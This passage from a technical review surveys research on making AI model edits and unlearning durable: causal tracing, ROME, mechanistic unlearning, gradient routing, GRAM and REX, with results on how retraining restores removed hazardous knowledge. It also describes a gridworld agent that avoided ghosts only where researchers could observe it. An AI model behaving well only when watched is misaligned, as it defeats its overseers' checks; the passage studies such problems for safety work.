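| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 |

Four of the five methods lowered the model's score on similar concepts by about 20 points. UCE largely avoided this drop, but the model could still draw the erased concept more than 40% of the time. Artists' styles were harder to separate. After Receler erased one artist's style, accuracy on similar artists fell from 69% to 23%. Eleven people compared images from the original and edited models and tended to prefer those from the original.

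The synonyms are a mild test of new inputs, and every method was less effective on them than on the concept's main name. Amara and colleagues did not otherwise test a distribution shift. They tried to limit the damage by adding related concepts, such as tigers and panthers, to the list the eraser should preserve. This improved the tigers, but the more related concepts they added, the more often cats reappeared.

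## Do weight edits last longer when aimed at the components that do the work?

A developer can change a model's weights instead of changing its activations while it runs. One example is unlearning, which trains the model to lose its knowledge of a dangerous topic. If only one part of the network stores that knowledge, editing that part should keep the knowledge from coming back when someone rewords a question or trains the model further. This argument holds only if the network is modular in the computational sense and the editing method finds the right part.

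### Causal tracing

Causal tracing looked like such a method. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a language model continued with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" lowered the probability to 0.001. The researcher then runs the noised prompt again, but at one token and layer puts back the activation from the original run:

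tracing effect = P(Seattle | noised prompt with one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noised prompt)

A large effect means that the restored activation carried information about the fact. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once. On average, the effects were largest in fairly early MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. Two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, were therefore designed to edit early MLPs. ROME rewrites one MLP matrix so that the model gives a new answer, and MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. Both worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where models store facts.

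In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits to individual facts work better at layers with larger tracing effects. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT make their edits. The researchers used ROME to insert a false answer at various layers and measured success as the share of the possible increase in that answer's probability that the edit achieved. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). Across all tested layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

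ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little room for tracing to help. Hase and colleagues therefore tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing effects explained at most a further 3.2%. The relationship with tracing effects was strongest for a goal designed to imitate causal tracing by requiring the edited model to answer a noised prompt correctly. The results were similar for paraphrased prompts, but paraphrasing is only a mild change of inputs, and all the prompts were short factual statements in English.

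### Why location and control come apart

Tracing effects measure where information passes through the network, but an edit can work anywhere it can change the output. Suppose an MLP in layer 5 adds 4 to the score of "Paris" when the prompt asks for the capital of France, and no other layer contributes. An edit in layer 20 can still make the model answer "Rome" by adding 8 to the score of "Rome". Hase and colleagues suggest that edits override stored information in this way, and that many layers could store a given fact even though only some do.

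In this example the edit works, but the original information still reaches layer 20. If another kind of prompt makes the model use that information by a different route, or if later training cancels the added 8, the model will answer "Paris" again. So an edit's location might affect how long it lasts, even if it hardly affects whether the edit works at first.

For the same reason, a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model produces a behavior. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated a method for making the model Alpaca-7B more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens. They chose the heads where probes best distinguished true answers from false ones. When the edits used difference-of-means vectors, these heads worked much better than random ones. But when the edits were optimized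 for each location, 16 random heads often did as well as the chosen 16, and both did about as well as all the heads together. Of 24 heads tested singly, five were just as effective, and none of the five had high probing accuracy. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so the experiment can't show whether edits to the chosen heads would hold up better on other data.

Unlearning gives similar results. In controlled experiments described in the survey *SoK* (2025), changing randomly selected regions removed knowledge just as effectively as changing localized ones. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) inserted invented facts through known parameters and used a score that identified those parameters almost perfectly. Yet the storage location was the better place to edit for only 17 of 36 facts, about what chance would give. Editing through LoRA,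 which trains small matrices added to the model's own, was better for 35 of them. The best place to edit also depended on the training objective. The weights selected under two closely related objectives overlapped by only about a quarter.

### Editing where the model looks facts up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that localization can help if it finds the components that look up a fact rather than those that turn it into an answer. In their account, when a model names an athlete's sport, early MLPs add the sport to the activations for the athlete's name, and later heads and MLPs extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods that rank components by their effect on the output, including causal tracing, tend to select the extraction components. Editing those leaves the sport in the activations, so a prompt in a different format may still elicit it.

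To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to predict the sport at each layer and chose the MLPs where accuracy rose quickly. These were in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They also used CounterFact, a dataset of varied facts whose answers don't fall into a few categories that a probe could learn. For CounterFact, they chose the MLPs that most affected the answer through the extraction components.

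They then trained only the chosen components, penalizing damage to other facts and to general text. Lookup, causal tracing and random selection each used the same number of parameters. The tasks were to give 16 or 64 athletes a false sport, to change every athlete in one sport to golf, to unlearn one sport entirely, and to insert 16 or 64 false answers from CounterFact. The table shows the results of unlearning basketball, where a good edit has low numbers in the first two columns and a high number in the third. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

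| Components trained | Basketball players still named correctly | The same in multiple-choice format | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The multiple-choice test shifts the inputs by asking about the same facts in a new format. Attribution patching seemed to remove the knowledge completely, but the model still answered more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The lookup edit was the most robust, but training the whole model came within 9 points of it. Most of the difference between localization methods therefore comes from how badly the output-based ones did.

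Lookup had a larger advantage when the edit assigned selected athletes a false sport. On multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup location chose the new sport more often than models edited at any other location, by more than 40 percentage points. When the edit reassigned every athlete in a sport to golf, most methods performed about equally, with lookup slightly ahead on multiple choice.

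Guo and colleagues also tested retraining. They taught the edited models the correct sports for half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. This supports the idea that edits to the extraction stage hide information that remains available. However, according to the appendix, training the whole model, all the MLPs or random components was "competitive" with lookup, so retraining gives weaker evidence that lookup is better than no localization.

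On the other tasks, retraining did not distinguish between the methods. Relearning that half of a group of athletes play basketball makes it reasonable to guess that the rest do too, and models regained 100% accuracy regardless of where they had been edited. On CounterFact, no model regained more than 7%, so the retraining was too weak to show which edits would withstand a stronger attempt.

### When the true location is known

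All these experiments depend on how well researchers can locate the knowledge. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training models with 1 and 7 billion parameters so that invented people's personal details updated only predetermined weights. It then scored unlearning methods by how well the size or direction of their weight changes distinguished those weights from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, while a simple method given the true location scored 0.915.

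The researchers next trained the models to answer questions about other people's details, then asked up to 200 times for each detail the models were supposed to have forgotten. The method that used the true location leaked the fewest email addresses. For numerical details, however, the existing method SimNPO did equally well, and a third method leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. Knowing the location can therefore make removal more durable, but some edits survived retraining without it. These models had a true location because their training created one, and knowledge in an ordinary model may be more spread out.

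The results seem to conflict with the finding that the storage location is often not the best place to edit, possibly because the two studies used different tests. Qian and colleagues measured forgetting and side effects when unlearning ended, whereas Boglioni and colleagues also tested what knowledge came back after more training. In the Paris and Rome example, the edit in layer 20 would do well when unlearning ends but might fail after more training.

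Even a well-aimed edit can disappear if it changes each weight too little. Developers often round weights to fewer bits to save memory. If rounding keeps only multiples of 0.1, changing a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 has no effect, because both become 0.5. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) calculates that when unlearning has to preserve other abilities, the changes are large enough to survive 4-bit rounding only if they are limited to fewer than 0.001% of the weights. Its method therefore finds the relevant circuit and sets a minimum size for each change.

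### Circuits move during later training

The components that do the work can also change after they have been located. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B through fine-tuning. A circuit is the weight matrices, and the connections between them, that matter most for a task. They measured how far a circuit moved by estimating each connection's effect on the output before and after training and adding up the absolute changes. If one connection's effect falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the distance is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

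Circuits moved even when the model had answered every training example correctly from the start. Attention usually moved more than MLPs. The researchers relate this to earlier work suggesting that attention supports skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence, while MLPs store facts. Training on repeated sequences moved the attention part of the circuit by 1.65 (in normalized units) and the MLP part by 0.84. Training on a dataset of facts moved them by 1.15 and 0.46. On a pronoun task that the model already did well, however, the MLPs moved slightly more than attention.

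If circuits move during training, a developer who trains only the components that matter now may freeze others that would have mattered later. On arithmetic, training 800 components from the initial circuit gave better accuracy than training every component, but it was not substantially better than training 800 random ones. Localization did help when Chen and colleagues took the circuit from a model that had already finished training. That result supports their explanation that circuits move, but the method isn't practical because the developer has to do the training first to find the circuit.

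The same explanation could account for the conflicting results about localization. Most successful applications concern facts, whose circuits are mainly in MLPs and move little, so a circuit located earlier can still be used. To test this, the researchers unlearned hazardous biology knowledge and the skill of continuing repeated sequences. For biology, targeting the circuit instead of random components improved forgetting by 2.0 percentage points and raised accuracy by 1.6 points on a task the model was meant to retain. For repeated sequences, the improvements were 0.3 and 0.8 points. The benefit was larger for biology, as predicted, but the differences are too small to explain why some studies report large benefits.

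Movement also doesn't explain why causal tracing failed in GPT-J, where the edits concerned facts in MLPs and didn't involve long training. The distinction between looking facts up and extracting them explains that case better. Both problems may be real, since a method can find the wrong components or find the right ones too early.

Qian and colleagues tested a partial remedy that reconsiders the choice of weights partway through unlearning. In their main evaluation with one objective, it improved six of twelve results and left the other six unchanged. The median gain was close to zero. The lack of losses is expected, because the method compares the final outcomes and can always keep its original choice.

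None of these experiments tested whether a finished edit lasts longer through training on something else when its circuit has moved less. Circuit movement could still help explain why refusals returned in Glass and colleagues' models even though the edit stayed almost intact in the weights. Refusal vectors work mostly through attention, so if the contrast between skills and facts extends to refusal, further training may move refusal away from the edited components sooner than it would move a fact.

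### Proving what an edit does

All the evidence so far comes from tests on particular prompts. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, instead prove that an edit works for every input in a continuous region. In their simplest setting, a network has one output for skill A and another for skill B, and a skill is present when its output is above zero. Removing A over a region R means that

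g_A(x) ≤ 0 for every x in R

where g is the edited network. Preserving B means that its output stays on the correct side of zero throughout B's own regions. A program called a solver searches for an input that breaks the claim. If it proves that there is none, the claim is certified. The certified radius is how far the region can expand in every direction before the proof fails.

For small networks of on-off units, the solver can give an exact answer by considering every combination of on and off states. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so for a standard transformer the researchers instead calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits on each output. This method can fail to prove a true claim but never proves a false one.

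| Network | Dimensions of input varied | Removal radius | Preservation radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 16 hidden units | 2 | at least 0.6 | 0.0996 |
| Simplified transformer, 8 numbers per activation, 2 heads | 48 | 0.0156 | 0.0125 |
| Standard transformer, 64 numbers per activation, 2 layers with 4 heads each | 448 | 0.0091 | 0.0079 and 0.0098 |

The last row has two preservation claims, one for each side of B's decision rule. The radii in that row are lower limits, and the researchers' attacks first broke the three claims at 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. Even this network is far smaller than Llama 2-7B-Chat.

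The researchers also prove that no finite list of tests can replace such a certificate if the tester sees only outputs and chooses inputs by a fixed rule. Any finite list leaves gaps between the tested inputs, and three hidden units can produce a narrow spike inside one gap while contributing nothing elsewhere. A network that keeps the skill only within that spike passes every test. They built a network that passed 40,401 tests although the skill survived in a band 0.0006 wide.

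Ordinary training can also produce such pockets. Uddin and colleagues found them after edits to three of 160 small trained networks with four or five inputs, and each pocket filled less than 1.5 millionths of the input space. A thousand random tests would miss a pocket of that size at least 99.8% of the time. Random testing can still show that failures are rare, which may be enough for ordinary use but not for defending against jailbreaks.

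### A guarantee over a region or an expectation from modularity

A certificate requires a precise definition of the skill. The researchers used skills with exact rules, such as recognizing whether an input contains more opening than closing quotation marks, or adding two numbers and taking the remainder. A computer can check any output against these rules. Nobody has such a rule for what counts as helping someone cultivate a pathogen. A developer could use a classifier to define harmful answers, but the proof would then cover only the answers the classifier labels harmful.

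The developer also has to specify the region of inputs the proof must cover. For the simplified transformer, the proof covers every sequence of tokens the model accepts, along with small changes to the numbers that represent them. In the standard transformer, a radius alone doesn't cover all these sequences, because replacing one token with its nearest alternative moves the input about 324 times as far as the certified radius. The proof applies only to one fixed set of weights, so the developer would have to repeat it after any further training.

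A certificate can hold within its region even if the network isn't modular. In the standard transformer, the researchers found no separable group of heads and MLPs responsible for skill A. They instead blocked attention at certain positions, and could still prove that this removed A and preserved B. Modularity can give some reason to expect an edit to work on inputs that nobody specified, but only if the assumptions about features, edits and later layers hold for those inputs.

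In one simple case, modularity itself guarantees that an edit won't affect another skill. If a network has a single hidden layer and none of the edited units connects to the output for skill B, then removing those units, or steering them at any strength, leaves B unchanged on every possible input, and therefore under any distribution shift. But such complete separation is unlikely in a large model. Even in the simplified transformer, removing A reduced the certified radius for B from 0.034 to 0.013, and with a difference-of-means vector, no strength both removed A and preserved B.

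## Does training a network to be modular make removal more durable?

Ordinary training doesn't confine knowledge of a dangerous topic to one part of a network, so a developer has to find that knowledge before deleting it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning, and that models aren't organized in a way that makes such knowledge easy to extract. A developer could instead choose in advance which parameters will learn the topic, then delete them after training.

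### Gradient routing

During training, backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the prediction error. This quantity is the gradient, and training uses it to update the weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which weights learn from which text by masking the gradient. At a chosen layer, an activation h becomes

m × h + (1 − m) × stop(h)

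where stop(h) has the same value as h but blocks the gradient. The result always equals h, so the mask m doesn't affect the model's predictions. With m = 1 the gradient passes through as usual, and with m = 0 it goes no further. Text about the topic therefore runs through the whole network but trains only the parts that the developer has left unmasked.

To remove a topic, Cloud and colleagues first add extra neurons to some layers. They then train the model from scratch. When it trains on selected words in texts about the topic, they reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero. Finally, they delete the extra neurons and fine-tune the model briefly on other text to repair the damage.

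They tested this on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The topic was any story that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, about a fifth of the data. They compared gradient routing with three alternatives:

- Data filtering trains a new model from scratch without the forest stories.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on the topic.
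- DEMix gives forest stories and other stories separate MLPs, so that the developer can delete the forest ones.

The researchers also hid the labels of some forest stories, so every method treated them as ordinary stories. After each removal, they retrained the model on 64 forest stories and measured how well it predicted other forest stories.

When some forest stories were unlabeled, gradient routing removed more than any other method, including filtering, both before and after retraining, but the model performed worse on the other stories. When all forest stories were labeled, filtering resisted retraining best. Gradient routing did no better than RMU once the researchers corrected for its general damage, and retraining undid most of RMU's effect. So with complete labels, giving the topic its own neurons made its removal no more durable than ordinary unlearning did. Combining the two methods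 worked better than either alone.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage when labels are missing to an effect they call absorption. On labelled stories, the extra neurons learn to predict forest words. They are also active on unlabelled forest stories, where they already reduce the error, so the rest of the network has less to learn. DEMix can't benefit from this because its forest MLPs never process the unlabelled stories.

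Absorption can also capture concepts that weren't labeled. In a model with 303 million parameters, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single coordinate of the activations. After training, that coordinate also promoted "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". This helps if a developer has failed to label some harmful text, but it also means the developer doesn't fully control what the deletion removes.

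A test on a model with 700 million parameters gave less clear results. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the deletion initially harmed performance on both. They then fine-tuned the model on general text and retrained it on two virology documents. Afterwards, loss on virology text was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher on general text. This difference suggests that the model lost some virology knowledge, but retraining on two documents is a weak attempt to recover it.

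### Practising for the deletion

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changed the method in two ways. The earlier method blocks the gradient at an activation, which distorts the gradients that reach earlier layers and still lets text about the topic update the matrix that writes the layer's output. The new method, selective gradient masking, computes every gradient normally on text about the topic, then discards the gradients for weights outside a reserved set. It also prepares the network for the deletion of the reserved weights by setting them to zero while the model makes its predictions on some of the text that is clearly about other topics, so the remaining weights learn to work without them. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole network as usual.

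They first removed Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters trained on English and Spanish children's stories. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons for Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the remaining weights were free to learn from 144 million tokens of Spanish. Yet after the reserved parts were deleted, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% as many. Filtering the training data does not reduce the effect of unlabelled text in this way. This percentage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

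Next they removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The labels applied to whole articles, so articles on other subjects still contained some biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another, strictly filtered, without those on medicine, chemistry or the environment either. They then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. This took 13 million tokens of biology after RMU, 85 million after ordinary filtering, and 92 million after either strict filtering or selective gradient masking.

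Part of this resistance could come from the masked model being slightly worse in general. The researchers therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all the models started out equally good on general topics. The masked model then relearned biology about as fast as the model with ordinary filtering, but still far more slowly than the model treated with RMU.

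On general topics, the masked model was as good as an ordinary model trained with about 5% or 6% less compute. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, it matched an ordinary model trained with 38% less compute, a loss between those from ordinary filtering (7%) and strict filtering (67%). Even with the reserved weights in place, it predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute, so the main results provide little evidence about deleting a well-developed skill. Looser masking reduced the biology loss to 30% before deletion, and deletion raised it to 88%, so the reserved weights held much more biology but the removal was less complete.

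### Does it work in larger models?

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several topics and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each topic to every layer. Text about a topic always trains that topic's module, and in the main experiment it also trained the rest of the network half the time. GRAM switches on a random module for some ordinary batches, so that the network works with or without it. A developer can produce models with different abilities from one training run by choosing which modules to delete, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each model.

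The ratio measures how much of a topic remains as the share of ordinary training that would give the same performance on it, so a lower ratio means more thorough removal. The results in this table come from a small model trained on stories with complete labels. Retraining used 128 sequences from each removed topic.

| Method | Other stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
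| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning after training) | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios for removed topics are high even with filtering, because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict one kind of simple story by training on the other kinds. But retraining restored the topics almost completely after MaxEnt and only partly after GRAM or filtering.

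The larger models learned from web text, code and scientific papers. The removable topics were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Both methods removed topics more thoroughly in larger models, even after retraining on about half a million tokens per topic. The researchers trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes.

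LoRA adapters did about as well in the larger models. With this method, the developer trains the main network on filtered text, then freezes it and trains a small adapter for each topic. The similar results from such different methods suggest that durability depends mainly on keeping the topic's text from training the remaining weights, rather than on how the removable part is built. GRAM did better when half the training data had no labels. Its ratio for removed topics was then 0.60 in a model with 800 million parameters, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Its modules also worked well together, while adapters generally got worse when several were active.

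Roland and colleagues did not test whether the separation survives later training to follow instructions. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and, when it announced them, had not used GRAM in any of its production models.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

All these methods require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to create the separation in existing models. The two models whose names include their size have 26 and 35 billion parameters. The method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which every layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5, for example, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always active.

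In each layer, REX copies the eight experts that hazardous text uses most relative to general text, and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, while general text trains the original experts with the copies switched off. Two penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the copies. The developer then deletes the copies.

A control experiment shows that the copies held specific knowledge. After the extra training, the model Intern-S2 correctly answered 79.4% of the questions in WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Deleting the copies lowered this to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%. But guessing would give 25%, so most of the knowledge was still in the model. Applying RMU, an ordinary unlearning method, to the remaining experts removed much of the rest, and this step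 accounted for more than half of the total drop in biology accuracy in all three models.

To test durability, they fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life-science data removed. In their headline results, the copies were present during fine-tuning, so they absorbed many of the relevant updates, and the developer deleted them afterwards. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the finished model doesn't have the copies, so the results that apply to that person come from fine-tuning after the deletion. The table gives the percentage of WMDP-Bio questions answered correctly.

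| Model | Original | After REX | Fine-tuned with copies, then deleted | Fine-tuned after deletion | Best other unlearning method, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 63.0 | 76.0 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 55.7 | 60.8 |

Fine-tuning after the deletion restored 22 to 35 points, even with data unrelated to biology. This suggests the remaining weights still held much of the knowledge in suppressed form. REX was still more durable than the alternatives on biology, but its advantage in the last two columns is much smaller than in the headline results. On the cybersecurity test, Gemma fine-tuned after deletion scored 35.7% with REX and 35.5% with the best other method, so REX had no advantage on that test for a downloaded model.

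REX also removed harmless knowledge. In Intern-S2, accuracy on ordinary biology and health subjects fell to 68.2%, compared with 83.2% on other subjects. With RMU alone, the figures were 85.8% and 84.2%. The studies of smaller models fine-tuned them on hazardous text, but Jin and colleagues did not do this with their models, so their results don't show how the models would withstand a deliberate attempt to restore the hazardous knowledge.

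### Retraining is not the same test as new inputs

Durability under retraining is different from durability on new inputs, but for deletion the two are related. Deleted weights are missing for every prompt, whereas a steering vector's effect can change with the rest of the prompt. A new kind of prompt can therefore bring deleted knowledge back only if the remaining weights still encode it or let the model infer it. If a model relearns biology as slowly as one that never saw the articles, there is probably little hidden biology for a new prompt to reach. The Wikipedia and GRAM experiments therefore give some indirect evidence about new inputs. However, Qwen3.5's recovery after unrelated fine-tuning suggests that deletion may leave behind knowledge that new prompts could reach.

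Direct evidence is scarce. These studies of language models measured removal on the kind of text or questions targeted for removal, not on jailbreaks or translated requests. This matters because in Guo and colleagues' basketball experiment, an edit that seemed complete in one format failed on multiple-choice questions. A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, for example by pasting in a scientific paper. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as filtering is.

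An experiment by Cloud and colleagues comes closer to testing whether an edit to behaviour carries over. A simulated agent moved around a five-by-five grid with a diamond and a ghost, and the researchers wanted it to go only to diamonds. In a small share of cases they could observe which one it had reached, and they routed the training update to a diamond module or a ghost module accordingly. In all other cases, the agent received the same reward for either. The agent could detect whether the researchers could observe a square. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid ghosts that they could observe and to approach nearby ones that they couldn't.

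With only the diamond module switched on, the agent headed for diamonds even when neither square was observed. With 5% of squares observed, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many squares observed. The edit therefore carried over from labelled cases to unlabelled ones. A developer would want the same from an edit to a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. But the agent had encountered many unobserved squares during training, so they were not a new kind of input.

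### Modularity that nobody specified

All these experiments test engineered separation, because a person decided where the boundary should be and labelled the data to match. The argument from ICM instead requires a network to find the boundaries itself because they exist in the world. Roland and colleagues point to earlier work in which this mostly didn't happen. The routers of ordinary mixture-of-experts models don't reliably separate subjects, and a training penalty that favoured clusters with few connections between them produced smaller circuits but no more specialization.

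Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, found a penalty that does work on toy problems. Their main task had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a nonlinear function of one input. An ordinary network learned the task but mixed the inputs together along the way. When the researchers added random noise to each neuron in proportion to its activity, the network instead developed four separate channels. They obtained the same result without noise by penalizing

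the sum of (outgoing weight)² × (activity of the neuron)²

over all connections. Noise of a constant size amounts to penalizing the squared weights alone. That sum doesn't change if the network blends its neurons by a rotation, so it gives no reason to keep the inputs apart. The successful penalty also takes activity into account, which makes blending costly in networks with suitable nonlinear neurons.

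This is evidence that a network can discover the structure of its task without labels, but the number of training examples needed grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. If anything similar holds for text, which varies in far more than four ways, the penalty alone is unlikely to separate the factors in a language model.

Qian and colleagues also tested whether modular networks generalize to new inputs, but for this they wired the separate channels by hand instead of using networks that had developed them. The networks learned a bell-shaped function of two inputs,

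f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²))

from examples in which both inputs had the same sign. The test used inputs with opposite signs. Networks with a separate channel for each input usually got these right, while fully connected networks did much worse. This is a test of distribution shift, though not of an edit, and it supports the claim that the right modular structure helps.

In two or three runs out of 20, however, the modular network found a different solution. In its simplest form, each channel squares its input but keeps the sign, and the network then adds the two results and ignores the sign of the total. For inputs of 0.5 and 0.5, this gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is the correct sum of squares. For 0.5 and −0.5, it gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the network outputs 1 instead of 0.37. Both solutions fit every training example perfectly and keep the two inputs in separate channels, so neither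 the training data nor the wiring could rule out the wrong one.
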